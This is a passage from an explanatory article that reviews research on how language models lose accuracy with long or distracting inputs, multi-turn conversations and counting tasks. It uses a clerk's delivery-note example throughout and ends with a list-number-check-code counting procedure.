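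The researchers then masked the filler so that the two open models could not attend to it, but kept the question and evidence as far apart as before.

| Task | Llama-3.1-8B, no filler | Llama-3.1-8B, 30,000 masked tokens | Mistral-7B, no filler | Mistral-7B, 30,000 masked tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three variables | 97.0% | 47.0% | 66.0% | 32.0% |
| GSM8K | 86.1% | 66.5% | 64.5% | 49.4% |
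| MMLU | 62.8% | 41.7% | 53.8% | 42.0% |
| HumanEval | 57.3% | 7.3% | 34.8% | 26.9% |

The distance between the evidence and the question probably causes these losses. Dilution cannot explain them, since masked tokens receive no attention weight. Du and colleagues suggest that training biases models towards some positions over others.

Distance between the evidence and the question doesn't fully explain the loss either. When white space came before both, leaving them adjacent, accuracy still fell by up to 20 points for Llama and 17 for Mistral. The spaces could still have drawn attention away from the evidence. The effect of "length alone" may therefore combine distance with diluted attention. Testing masked filler in front of both parts would remove both effects, and any remaining loss would need a third explanation.

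For the clerk, this suggests putting the question directly next to the delivery note. It would shorten the distance but leave the dilution.

### When the right passage is harder to recognise

Many tests of long inputs hide one sentence, the "needle", in a long text and ask about it. Good models score almost perfectly on the simple version because the needle shares words with the question. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) gave a harder version to 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which all have successors. It varied how closely the needle matched the question and tested each needle-question pair at eight input lengths and eleven needle positions.

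On short inputs, the better models found even needles that had little in common with the question. As the input grew, their accuracy fell faster on those needles than on ones that closely matched the question. The needle and question stayed the same, so their difficulty alone cannot explain the decline. The needle's position made no notable difference.

Distractors also did more harm in longer inputs. In one test, the needle was a classmate's advice to write every week, and a distractor gave a professor's advice to write every day. One distractor lowered accuracy, and four lowered it further. Claude models tended to reply that they could not find an answer, while GPT models more often gave a wrong answer confidently. Chroma sells software for searching documents, so it has an interest in showing that long inputs cause problems, but it has published its code.

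In *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models*, Dhara and Sheth (2026) found large losses at far shorter lengths. They took a passage of up to 256 tokens around each answer and added other passages from the same dataset until the input reached 2,048 tokens. GPT-4.1 fell from 57.5% to 30.5% on HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts, but only from 63.5% to 57.0% on SQuAD, where one passage is enough. GPT-4.1 mini showed the same pattern. Newer models have since replaced both.

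They offer a simple explanation based on dilution. If attention spreads evenly, evidence of *s* tokens in an input of *L* tokens receives a share of *s*/*L*, and a question that needs *k* pieces of evidence succeeds at a rate proportional to

(*s*/*L*)ᵏ

By this formula, increasing the input from 256 to 2,048 tokens would leave one-eighth of the original accuracy for *k* = 1 and one sixty-fourth for *k* = 2. GPT-4.1 kept 90% of its accuracy on SQuAD and 53% on HotpotQA. The formula correctly gives HotpotQA the larger loss but greatly overstates both losses, as one would expect if trained attention heads give unrelated text little weight.

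The study shows little about length itself. Its filler consists of real passages that can distract the model from the evidence, and of the 27 points the model lost on HotpotQA, it had already lost 17 by 512 tokens. The same model's average score barely changed with 10,000 tokens of pseudo-words, although those questions did not depend on a supplied passage. The 256 tokens around a HotpotQA answer may also omit another fact needed to answer the question.

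### Olympiad problems after Shakespeare

Unlike the experiments described so far, which measure whether the answer is right, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, also measured how much a model reasons before it answers. They gave five reasoning models the same problems in four settings: alone, after 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays, in the second turn of a chat that began with another problem, and in the same message as another problem. The prompt labelled the plays as old data and marked where they ended, so nothing in it suggested that the plays contained clues.

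The table shows accuracy, with the average number of reasoning tokens per problem in brackets. The olympiad set has 400 mathematics problems with short answers.

| Problems | Model | Alone | After Shakespeare | Second turn | Paired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad | Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% (28,771) | 67.8% (16,415) | 67.0% (17,404) | 62.4% (20,165) |
| Olympiad | Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% (9,240) | 67.0% (6,252) | 71.0% (7,530) | 52.8% (5,635) |
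| Olympiad | gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% (24,180) | 64.0% (11,876) | 69.3% (19,831) | 64.0% (17,408) |
| Olympiad | Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8% (23,090) | 80.3% (19,879) | 82.5% (21,693) | 67.0% (13,653) |
| Olympiad | Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% (29,615) | 70.8% (23,380) | 72.8% (30,421) | 65.0% (19,630) |
| GPQA-Diamond | Qwen3.5-27B | 85.1% (12,364) | 82.1% (6,939) | 83.8% (4,722) | 83.6% (7,279) |
| GPQA-Diamond | Gemma 4 31B | 84.1% (3,638) | 82.6% (2,047) | 78.5% (1,353) | 79.8% (2,219) |
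| GPQA-Diamond | gpt-oss-120b | 78.3% (10,762) | 57.6% (3,711) | 72.5% (4,476) | 64.0% (7,466) |
| GPQA-Diamond | Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 89.6% (12,927) | 89.6% (10,922) | 88.7% (3,334) | 89.4% (7,918) |
| GPQA-Diamond | Kimi K2 Thinking | 81.6% (11,121) | 78.0% (7,619) | 73.2% (4,669) | 70.7% (7,635) |

In 29 of the 30 comparisons, the model reasoned less than when it was given the problem alone. The exception was Kimi K2 Thinking in the second turn of the olympiad test. Google, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi, have since released newer models.

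Some of the smaller drops in accuracy may be due to chance. If a model's result changes on a quarter of the 400 olympiad problems, chance can shift a comparison by about 5 percentage points in either direction. When the problems follow Shakespeare text, Qwen, Gemma and gpt-oss lose more than that, but Kimi and Gemini do not. In a follow-up on 30 olympiad problems, Rodionov and colleagues ran Gemma and gpt-oss 50 times per problem in each setting. Accuracy dropped mostly on problems of medium and high difficulty.

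On the easier MATH-500 problems, adding a few hundred tokens of filler shortened Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning by 18%, and longer filler shortened it by about half. With reasoning switched off, the model's visible answers shrank by only 19%.

### Why the reasoning ends sooner

The models found a solution only a little faster, and mainly cut the reasoning that came afterward. On MATH-500, Qwen3-32B wrote an average of 3,421 reasoning tokens when given a problem alone and 2,375 when the problem followed Shakespeare text. It first stated a possible answer after 797 tokens in the first case and 698 in the second. It therefore wrote 99 fewer tokens before that answer and 947 fewer on later steps, such as checking the answer or trying another method.

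Shorter checking could still result from differences in the earlier reasoning. To rule this out, Rodionov and colleagues took reasoning that Qwen3-32B had almost finished, removed the last 64 tokens and had the model write 64 new ones. They kept the question and the earlier reasoning the same and changed only the filler before them. The table shows how often the new tokens ended the reasoning or contained a word typical of second thoughts.

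| Filler above the reasoning | Reasoning ended | "Wait" | "Alternatively" | "But" | "Maybe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 11% | 17% | 46% | 23% |
| 128 tokens | 26% | 10% | 11% | 38% | 17% |
| 16,000 tokens | 46% | 5% | 5% | 20% | 9% |

The filler therefore made this model more likely to stop where it would otherwise have kept checking. The result is less general than the paper suggests. When the researchers repeated the test on Gemma 4 31B, the Shakespeare text had almost no effect (35.5% of continuations ended, compared with 35.0% without it), although an earlier chat turn raised the share to 56.8%.

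Filler also made Qwen3-32B express more confidence in its partial solutions. The model gave its highest rating to 62% of the solutions it had written without filler. When 16,000 tokens of filler were placed above the same solutions, it gave that rating to 90%. Adding filler above a solution does not make the solution more likely to be right, so at least one of these sets of ratings is poorly calibrated.

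### Does less reasoning cause the errors?

On the olympiad problems, accuracy fell most where reasoning shrank most. Across five models, each tested with the problem placed after Shakespeare and with the problem in a second turn, the correlation between the two losses is 0.92 (our calculation from the table). On GPQA it is only 0.38. Each model contributes two of the ten values, so they are not independent, but the contrast suggests that checking at length helps more on olympiad mathematics than on science questions.

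Gemini 3 Flash Preview is the clearest counterexample. When GPQA questions came in a second turn, it used 74% fewer reasoning tokens and lost less than one point. Much of the reasoning it writes when given a GPQA question alone may therefore be unnecessary. In contrast, gpt-oss-120b used 66% fewer tokens and lost 20.7 points when GPQA questions followed Shakespeare text. In *Lost in the Noise*, random documents lowered the same model's GPQA score by only 2.9 points, so the larger loss may depend on the length or set-up of the test.

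Making a model check its work again can recover some of the lost accuracy, especially if the filler is removed first. Rodionov and colleagues took olympiad solutions that models had written with Shakespeare's plays in the context and added "Wait, let's check everything again." With the plays still there, Gemma's accuracy rose from 67.0% to 68.3% and Qwen3.5-27B's from 67.8% to 68.5%. Removing the plays before the check raised accuracy to 71.8% and 69.3%, which recovered most of Gemma's loss but less than a quarter of Qwen's. The filler apparently makes checks less effective as well as less likely.

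Training also restored most of the reasoning's length but little of its accuracy. The researchers trained Olmo-3-7B, a small open model, on examples with irrelevant text in front. When a problem followed 32,000 tokens of earlier chat, this training lengthened the model's reasoning from 1,611 to 2,606 tokens, close to the 2,869 it wrote for a problem alone. Its accuracy rose only from 89.1% to 89.8%, far below the 96.1% it reached without the chat.

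### How other distractors can lengthen reasoning

Filler shortens reasoning, but in NoisyBench, distractors that resembled the question made models write more. A model spends tokens working out which text matters, solving the problem, and checking the answer. Both results can hold if a distractor affects these parts separately. Qwen3-32B mentioned the Shakespeare play used as filler only a handful of times in 500 problems, and each time it moved on at once. Dismissing the play adds almost no tokens, so the total falls when the model checks less.

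An older delivery note takes longer to rule out than a canteen notice. Suppose the assistant uses 800 tokens to solve the clerk's problem and 2,200 to check the answer when the relevant note appears alone. When that note appears below canteen notices, the assistant might use 700 and 1,500. When it appears below older delivery notes, the assistant might use the same 700 and 1,500, plus 2,000 to compare dates and suppliers. The total would then be 4,200 tokens instead of the original 3,000, even though the assistant used fewer tokens to check its answer.

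Adding text on the same subject as the problem does not necessarily lengthen reasoning. When Rodionov and colleagues replaced Shakespeare with olympiad lemmas and their proofs, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3.5-27B reasoned slightly less than they had with Shakespeare and did about as well. The lemmas were mathematical, but nothing suggested that they were part of the problem. Reasoning length may depend on whether the model has to consider the added text as possible evidence.

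This explanation is untested, because neither study measured the two parts of the reasoning separately for both kinds of distractor. Counting tokens before and after the first possible answer would test it. If the explanation is right, question-like distractors should lengthen the first part, and both kinds should shorten the second. Total length is a poor warning sign, since an assistant can fail after unusually short or unusually long reasoning. Questions given as images can also shorten a model's output, possibly for different reasons.

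### The model's own earlier mistakes

If the assistant guesses that five items are missing before the clerk explains the ticks, the guess stays in the context above every later message.

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) tested this kind of conversation on 15 models, including GPT-4.1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which all have successors. They split complete instructions for six kinds of task into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, which suggests he needs three hours. The user later adds that two melt every 15 minutes, which raises the answer to five hours.

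When models received an instruction in pieces over several turns, their scores averaged 39% lower than when they received the complete instruction at once. They kept 95% of their score when all the pieces came in one message, so rewording the instruction into pieces did little harm. Over several turns, the models' best attempts at a task got only 16% worse, but the gap between good and bad attempts more than doubled. Two turns were enough to cause the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the two models tested with fewer pieces.

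On maths and programming tasks, the model averaged 30.9% in conversations where it first proposed an answer in the first fifth, and 64.4% where it waited until the last fifth. This difference does not prove that answering early lowered the scores, because the problems that led to early answers may also have been harder.

In a more direct comparison, GPT-4o scored 90.9% when it received only the list of pieces and 76.6% when a final message restated all the pieces after the conversation. The last message contained the whole task in both cases, so the 14-point loss came from the earlier conversation.

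That conversation contains the user's messages as well as the model's. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of the two in five models, including the more recent GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. They kept the user's messages, replaced each of the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. The average score rose by 2.7 points. On a selected set of 264 conversations, it rose by 6.9 points with the short replacement and by 6.8 when they repeated the word to match the length of the original reply. Shortening the replies therefore made almost no difference beyond removing their content.

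Li and colleagues also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had worse results than the single-message version. Most replacements didn't change the result, but in 63.7% of the conversations at least one improved it. Chance probably contributed to these improvements, because each conversation had been chosen for its bad result and then got about six new attempts.

The small average gain suggests that a model's own replies account for only part of the loss in conversations. Another part may come from search, before the model reads the evidence. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found that splitting a question into conversational pieces changes which documents a search returns, even when the meaning stays the same. But models also did worse in conversations when they used no search.

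Deleting every earlier reply would remove useful text too. In *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a benchmark of long dialogues, the model's earlier replies helped it follow inconspicuous instructions in one kind of task, but removing those replies reduced errors in another. Turning on reasoning raised scores for all five model families where it was optional, by 7.1 points for Kimi K2.5 and up to 14.0 for Qwen 3.6 Plus. Laban and Hayashi found that the reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 lost about as much performance as other models when instructions arrived in pieces. The two results are compatible because a model can score higher in conversations with reasoning and still fall just as far below its score when all the instructions come in a single message.

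### Long contexts and disordered ones

An email thread is disordered as well as long. People correct themselves, answer old messages and refer to one person by several names. *CL-bench Life* (2026), by Tencent's Hunyuan team and Fudan University, tests models on this kind of material with 405 tasks based on group chats, scattered notes, bank statements and activity logs. The contexts average 19,400 tokens and contain all the information needed to complete the tasks.

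Ten models solved an average of 13.8% of the tasks. GPT-5.4 did best at 19.3%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All three models now have successors. The scoring is strict, because an answer must meet all of about 13 criteria for the task to count as solved. If the criteria were independent, a model that met each one 88% of the time would solve 19% of the tasks. About 77% of GPT-5.4's answers met at least 60% of their criteria.

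Several models did worse on longer contexts when they worked without reasoning. With reasoning, performance did not consistently decline, and GPT-5.4 did best on contexts of more than 32,000 tokens, where it solved 23.1%. The researchers conclude that the main difficulty is organising messy and fragmented material.

That is plausible, but the comparison does not separate the effect of disorder from the effect of length. The longest contexts are mostly activity logs, which are also more structured than chats. The difficulty of these logs varies widely. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 34.1% of the tasks on game records, while no model solved more than 10.4% on fitness records. The type of record could therefore hide an effect of length. Testing the effect of disorder alone would require tidy versions of the same contexts, with the same facts and number of tokens.

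The errors show that the main problem was often using the material rather than finding it. Among failed answers, 76 to 84% misinterpreted or wrongly combined something in the context, while 35 to 45% left out something relevant (an answer could do both). In group chats, the most common error was confusion about people's roles. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, assumed that the person who had created a work channel was its most senior member, although someone else made the final decisions. An assistant reading the clerk's thread could make the same mistake and trust a colleague's count of the missing items over the warehouse manager's correction.

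## Why counting fails in messy text and images

To count correctly, a model must find every relevant item, count each only once and keep an exact total. The clerk's question requires checking all 20 lines for a tick, whereas a model can answer "Who signed the delivery note?" from one line, even if it overlooks the other 19.

A correct count does not prove that the model found the right items. Suppose it overlooks the missing item that cost 1,240 euros and wrongly includes a 900-euro item that did arrive. The count stays at four, but the total cost falls from 7,960 to 7,620 euros.

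### City scores hidden in essays

*Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (Shan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured how counting accuracy changes with the number of items and the length of the surrounding text. The study took passages of 1,000 to 20,000 tokens from Paul Graham's essays and inserted between 1 and 20 records, such as "In the 2024 city score audit, Seoul received a score of 86." The model had to say how many records each passage contained. There were 30 passages for each combination of count and length. The study made 12 comparisons between counting with and without reasoning, mostly by switching reasoning on and off in the same model.

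Even in short passages of 1,000 tokens, median counting accuracy without reasoning fell from 100% with 3 records to 30% with 10 and 0% with 20. The table shows average accuracy over all counts and lengths for seven of the 12 comparisons.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 31.8% | 94.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 47.7% | 98.0% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 29.2% | 79.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 54.8% | 98.8% |
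| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 28.4% | 59.8% |
| GLM-4 and GLM-Z1, 9B | 21.8% | 67.3% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 50.1% | 78.1% |

Reasoning raised the average score by 28 to 63 points across the 12 comparisons, but it helped less when many records were spread through a long text. On a wider range of lengths, up to 100,000 tokens, the averages with reasoning were 72.7% for Qwen3-32B and 87.6% for Gemma 4 31B. Qwen's decline may be partly because the test was run without the method that extends this model beyond its original 32,768 tokens. Alibaba has since released newer Qwen models.

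The clerk needs only the lines without a tick, so the assistant has to leave out ticked lines that look almost the same. Shan and colleagues ran a similar test with ten records in about 10,000 tokens, some about cities and the rest about flowers, and asked how many there were of one kind. Reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 32% to 96%, but Gemma 4 E4B's only from 30% to 62%.

### All at once or one by one

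A model without reasoning has to produce the number straight after the prompt. Shan and colleagues examined the attention heads of Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 E4B at that point and found some that spread their weight over most of the records. This is an awkward way to count because a head outputs a weighted average, and the average of ten identical vectors is the same as the average of five. The total has to come from some other difference, such as traces in each record's vector of how many records came before it.

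Those traces exist but are faint. Given the vector at the end of a record, a simple classifier correctly identified the record's position, from first to tenth, in only 46% of cases for Qwen and 40% for Gemma, compared with 10% for guessing.

With reasoning, the model lists the records. Just before it writes each entry, certain attention heads attend mostly to the next record. In an example with ten records, one of Qwen's heads gave the next record about 90% of the weight it gave to all ten. The vectors of the written entries also encode the running count more clearly. The classifier placed 98% of Qwen's entries correctly, but this comparison used only correct lists with numbered entries, and the numbers may have made the task easy. On lists without numbers, it correctly placed 70% of Qwen's entries and 48% of Gemma's.

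Two interventions support this account. Switching off the heads that find the next record raised the failure rate at that step by 60 percentage points in Qwen and 80 in Gemma, compared with 10 and 7 points for random heads in the same layers. Copying the vectors of a later entry into an earlier one usually made the model continue from the later position and skip a record (24 of 30 trials for Qwen and 21 of 30 for Gemma). A model thus keeps track of its place even without written numbers, and disturbing that internal state can make it skip an item.

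Once the list is complete, the model relies on it and hardly uses the passage. When the original records were erased from the model's internal state, accuracy stayed at 97% for Qwen and 70% for Gemma. When the list was erased instead, accuracy fell to 1% for Qwen and 15% for Gemma. If the model leaves a line out of its list, it will probably not correct the omission when it states the total.

A network can be trained to count by listing each item before giving the total or by giving the total directly. Shan and colleagues trained two small networks of the same design to count up to ten occurrences of certain letters. The one that wrote out each letter first reached 95% accuracy, and the one that answered directly reached 21%. They trained each network only once, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

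### How small errors add up

Shan and colleagues describe the two ways of counting with two simple formulas. If a model fetches *N* items one by one and fails at each step with probability γ, independently of the other steps, then

accuracy = (1 − γ)ᴺ

With a failure rate of 2% per step, accuracy is 0.98⁵, or 90%, for 5 items and 0.98²⁰, or 67%, for 20.

A model that takes in all the items at once produces something more like an estimate. Suppose the estimate varies around the true count with a standard deviation of *cN*, so that its spread grows in proportion to the count. Rounding gives the right number if the estimate is off by less than one half, which happens with probability

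accuracy = 2Φ(1 / (2*cN*)) − 1

Here Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *x*. With a spread of 5% of the count, the standard deviation for 5 items is 0.25, so one half is two standard deviations and accuracy is 95%. For 20 items, the standard deviation is 1, so one half is half a standard deviation and accuracy is 38%.

| Items | One by one, 2% failure per step | Estimate with a spread of 5% |
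|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 95% |
| 10 | 82% | 68% |
| 20 | 67% | 38% |
| 40 | 45% | 20% |

With these rates, estimating is slightly better than counting one by one for a handful of items and much worse for many. Even when counting one by one, a model can fail on only about one line in 390 if it is to get all 20 lines of a delivery note right 95% of the time.

The one-by-one formula fits the results well. When Shan and colleagues left out one count and predicted it from the others, the typical error in the median accuracy was 3.6 points with reasoning. Without reasoning, the estimate formula was off by 15.2 points, because accuracy falls more steeply than the formula predicts. For example, by our calculation, a spread of 13% reproduces the median of 30% at 10 records in the shortest passages, but it would give 80% at 3 records and 15% at 20, where the models scored 100% and 0%.

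A good fit does not show that the steps fail independently. The formula also ignores errors that cancel, and the fitted failure rate covers every cause of a wrong total, including a reply that ran out of tokens. The rate rose with passage length, possibly because of diluted attention. If the same holds for the clerk's message, 8,000 tokens of email make a slip slightly more likely on each of the 20 lines, and these small increases compound across the lines.

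### The right count inside a wrong answer

Models can miscount even short lists. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to count the items in bracketed lists of 3 to 15 items, with no surrounding text. The models were Qwen 2.5 in three sizes, Gemma 2 27B, OLMo 2 32B, Llama 3.1 70B and a reasoning model built on Qwen 2.5. All of these families have newer versions. On lists of common English words, accuracy ranged from 30% to 86%.

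The errors followed patterns that random noise around the true count would not produce. Qwen2.5-32B correctly counted all lists of 10 common words but only 5% of lists of 11, for which it tended to answer 12. Random error that grows with the count cannot explain such a sharp drop from 10 to 11. Gemma 2 27B, like Qwen, often replaced an odd number with a nearby even one. Llama's wrong answers were too low 99% of the time, and OLMo repeatedly gave the same few mid-range numbers.

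All seven models were better at counting random strings than common words, by 7 to 24 points, even though the strings took about four times as many tokens per item. The strings were easier to tell apart, which may have outweighed any difficulty added by the extra tokens.

Ait Hou and colleagues then trained a linear readout, called a probe, to predict the true count from the vector at the position where the answer begins. When a model answered wrongly, the probe predicted the right count in 85 to 96% of cases, depending on the model. A probe trained on scrambled labels succeeded only about 7% of the time. The information had reached the end of the prompt, and the model failed later, when turning it into a number.

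However, a probe can read information that the model itself does not use. This probe, trained on lists of up to 10 items, also failed on every list of 11 to 15 items, for which it predicted about 10. The vectors therefore contain a count within a familiar range, but not one that continues indefinitely.

In their study of city scores, Shan and colleagues used a similar readout at the answer position in passages of about 10,000 tokens. It found the right count in 67% of cases for Qwen3-8B and 58% for Gemma 4 E4B. These figures are not directly comparable with the short-list results because the models and classifiers differ. Still, they suggest that models counting short, clean lists mostly fail at the last step, while in long text the count is often unclear before that step.

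Correcting the last step by changing the model's internals is difficult. Ait Hou and colleagues changed the output of one late component in Qwen2.5-32B, which corrected 84 answers but made 182 correct ones wrong. A similar change barely helped Gemma 2 27B, although both models are biased toward even numbers. Asking the model to list the items before answering worked far better. With this prompt, Qwen2.5-32B and Gemma 2 27B scored 98 to 100% on 120 lists each, and OLMo scored 100% on even-length lists and 97% on odd-length ones.

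Surrounding prose can also make a model miscount. When the items appeared in a paragraph about warehouse stock, Qwen's accuracy fell to 13% on even-length lists and almost zero on odd-length ones. A model that correctly counts the items in a bare list may therefore miscount the same items in an email.

### Where exact counting stops

In *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, Dai and Fan (2026) tested counting with identical items. They gave 205 models, without tools, a sequence such as "a, a, a, a" and asked how many times the letter occurred, starting with one item and adding more until the model failed. They define a model's counting capacity as the length up to which it gives the exact number more often than not.

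Every model eventually lost count, except in measurements cut short by the output limit. The median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627. Accuracy typically fell from above 80% to below 20% over a range about one-tenth the size of the model's capacity. A model with a capacity of 100 is nearly always right at 90 items and nearly always wrong at 110, so tests on short lists don't predict its failure on longer ones.

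The median rose from 27 for models released in 2024 to 56 for those released in 2026, but newer models do not always count further. The Claude models show large drops.

| Model | Capacity without reasoning | Capacity with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 580 | 627 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 618 | 622 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 158 | 156 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 133 | 109 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 179 | 132 |
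| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92 | 89 |

Gemini 3.7 Flash reached about 350, and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 96. All these models now have successors. Repeated measurements of the same model can differ by 20 to 30%, so most of the smaller differences in the table mean little. The drop from Opus 4.6 to 4.7 is far too large to be explained by this variation.

A small change in format can affect counting as much as a change of model. Claude Sonnet 5 counted to 89 when commas separated the letters but only to 19 when section signs (§) did. Gemini 3.7 Flash did equally well with both separators. OCR output that replaces one separator with another could therefore cause a miscount even if every item is intact.

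Some wrong answers look precise. When Gemini 3.7 Flash counted beyond its capacity in one test, 32 of its 47 errors were exactly 100 too low. The last two digits were correct, which makes the mistake hard to spot in a reply such as 197.

Language models can count far fewer items when other items are mixed in than when all the items are identical. Dai and Fan tested six open-weight models that had to answer immediately, mixing the target item with others. The models gave the exact count only 10 to 48% of the time, at numbers they had counted reliably when all the items were the same. A model that can count 50 identical items may therefore fail to find and count 20 items among others.

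### Why listing helps with cities and not with identical letters

Dai and Fan compared 77 pairs of configurations that differed only in whether reasoning was on. The median change in capacity was zero, although the median pair used 224 times as many output tokens with reasoning. This seems to contradict the gains of 28 to 63 points on the city scores.

The difference probably depends on whether the model can tell the items apart. Once a model has written "Seoul, 86", it can look for the record after the one about Seoul. If it has written "37" while counting a row of identical letters and then loses its place, it can't use its notes to find it again, because nothing in the row marks the thirty-seventh letter. In a related test, models had to follow objects that changed places, and they could write down each state by name. Reasoning raised capacity on this task by a median factor of 4.6 in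 13 models, but raised capacity for counting by a factor of only 1.07.

Suppose a delivery note lists 20 items, 16 of them ticked as delivered. Each line has an item name and an amount, so a model can list the lines and keep its place. But if OCR separates the columns, the ticks become identical marks with no item names attached. Most models can still count 16 ticks and subtract from 20 to get the number of missing items, but they can't work out the cost of those items without knowing which ones they are.

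### Two tasks at once

The clerk also asks for two results, a count and a sum. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) tested how well models keep several counts at once. The models had to count how often each of one, three or six words occurred in a Wikipedia paragraph. Each condition had 20 paragraphs, and a model passed if at least one of five attempts was right.

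On the longer paragraphs, GPT-4o's pass rate fell from 100% with one word to count to 30% with six. DeepSeek-R1's fell from 90% to 35% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 80% to 40%. OpenAI's o1 fell only from 100% to 95%, but it dropped below 40% when it had to count at least three words in much longer texts. The measure is generous because it allows five attempts, while a user may ask only once. All of these models have successors, so the figures are mainly useful for showing the pattern. Malek and colleagues attribute it to small errors that accumulate, as in the one-by-one formula.

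A second task in the same prompt can also interfere with counting. When Dai and Fan had Claude Sonnet 5 follow a chain of links as well as count, its counting capacity fell to 67% of the usual value in all five repetitions. With reading material of similar length instead, capacity stayed at 90% or more. Gemini 3.7 Flash showed its clearest drop, to 81%, alongside a task with a rule for recolouring a grid, but extra text of the same length accounted for about half of that drop. Several other combinations had no clear effect. The evidence that a second task harms counting is therefore weak, but the clerk can easily ask for the count and the sum separately.

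### When longer reasoning lowers the count

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) reports that on a counting task with distractors, models became less accurate as they reasoned for longer. The average result for city scores was the opposite, but the two findings are compatible. A model that has to list 15 records benefits from writing them down. When the answer is obvious and the prompt contains irrelevant numbers, further reasoning mostly gives the model more chances to use those numbers.

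In the city-score study, when a 100,000-token passage had only one record, Qwen3-32B answered correctly in 22 of 30 cases without reasoning and in 14 with it. In 12 cases, its reasoning reached the 4,096-token limit before it gave an answer. In nine of them it had begun to repeat phrases, and in the other three it kept listing years, paragraph numbers or supposed records. A higher limit might have led to more correct answers, but a model that treats ordinary essay text as records will not find the right total by reasoning for longer.

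The evidence on newer models is indirect. In Dai and Fan's table, Claude Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 have lower capacities with reasoning than without it, but the differences are within or close to the range of repeated measurements. One open-weight model lost 40% of its capacity with reasoning because it recounted the letters in groups and ran out of tokens. These tests used identical letters and no distractors, so they show that reasoning can still hurt counting, but not whether irrelevant numbers still mislead newer models. Testing that would require running the same counting questions with distractors at several levels of reasoning effort.

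### Counting objects in a photograph

Each item in text usually has at least one token of its own, but the number of visual tokens in a photograph has no fixed relation to the number of objects. If screws on a tray appear ten pixels wide, one patch of 28 × 28 pixels can hold four whole screws, and a single vector has to encode how many there are. A large box covers dozens of patches, which the model has to treat as one object.

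Hasani and colleagues studied counting in language models and vision-language models and, according to Dai and Fan, found an internal counter that updates with each item and uses separators as shortcuts. Objects in a photograph, such as loose screws in a tray, have no commas between them, though the ruled lines of a delivery note may partly serve the same purpose.

From this, one would expect four properties of an image to matter:

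- **Number.** More objects mean more chances to skip one, and in an image of fixed size each object also gets fewer pixels.
- **Type.** A printed box is easier to recognise than a faint pencil tick. Objects that usually come in a fixed number, such as twelve bottles in a crate, may tempt a model to give the usual number instead of the one in the picture.
- **Arrangement.** Rows give the model an order in which to list the objects. A heap has no obvious starting point, and objects in it hide each other.
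- **Distractors.** A stray pen stroke can pass for a tick, just as a flower record can pass for a city record.

To measure these effects, a tester would change one property at a time, for example by photographing the same 12 bottles first in a row, then spread out, then in a heap.

A model can miscount in three ways. It may fail to recognise an object, recognise every object but misjudge the quantity, or have a good internal estimate but state the wrong number. The tests below distinguish these failures without access to the model's internals.

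| Step | Test | Result that points to this step |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Cut the image into single lines or objects and ask what each one shows | Errors on the separate pieces |
| Judging the quantity | Show two whole images and ask which has more objects | Good recognition, but errors when the numbers are close |
| Stating the number | Give the model a correct written list of the objects and ask for the total | Errors although the list is right |

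Suppose a model can tell whether each of the 20 lines on a photographed delivery note is ticked when it sees them one at a time, and can count correctly from a written list, but wrongly reports five missing items when it sees the whole photograph. It is probably skipping lines or counting some more than once. Cutting the photograph into separate lines would fix this, but a sharper photograph might not.

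When models stated a wrong count for the short word lists, the right count could usually be read from their internal vectors. Errors on images may well also arise in the last step, when the model states its count. But the lists were clean text, and in an image with small or overlapping objects, the model may never form the right count. Researchers with access to a model's vectors could check this by training a probe on photographs with known numbers of objects.

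### List, number, check, then count with code

Shan and colleagues found that writing a list helps a model count even when its reasoning mode is off. They gave models passages of about 10,000 tokens containing 1 to 10 records, and asked them to write one line per record and then the total. Qwen3-8B listed every record exactly once, in order, and gave the right total in 297 of 300 cases. Gemma 4 E4B did so in 229. The same idea gives a four-step procedure for the clerk's question.

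1. **List every line, not only the missing items.** The model copies each line of the delivery note with its item, its amount and one of three labels: ticked, not ticked or unclear. If it listed only the missing items, a skipped line would leave no trace.
2. **Number the lines.** If the note has no line numbers, software can add them to the transcript before the model receives it. Two lines for the same item then remain distinct, and the model can return to line 13 if it loses its place.
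3. **Check the list.** Software confirms that the numbers 1 to 20 each occur once. The clerk compares the lines marked "unclear" with the photograph.
4. **Count with code.** A short program selects the lines labelled "not ticked", counts them and adds their amounts. In the example it returns 4 and 7,960.

The check in step 3 requires the line count. If the note does not show it, listing the lines again in a fresh query can reveal omissions. Suppose each listing has a 2% chance of missing any given line. If the misses are independent, there is a 0.04% chance that both listings miss it, and together they contain all 20 lines 99.2% of the time, compared with 67% for one listing. Shared errors make the real figure lower than 99.2%, as with two OCR systems.

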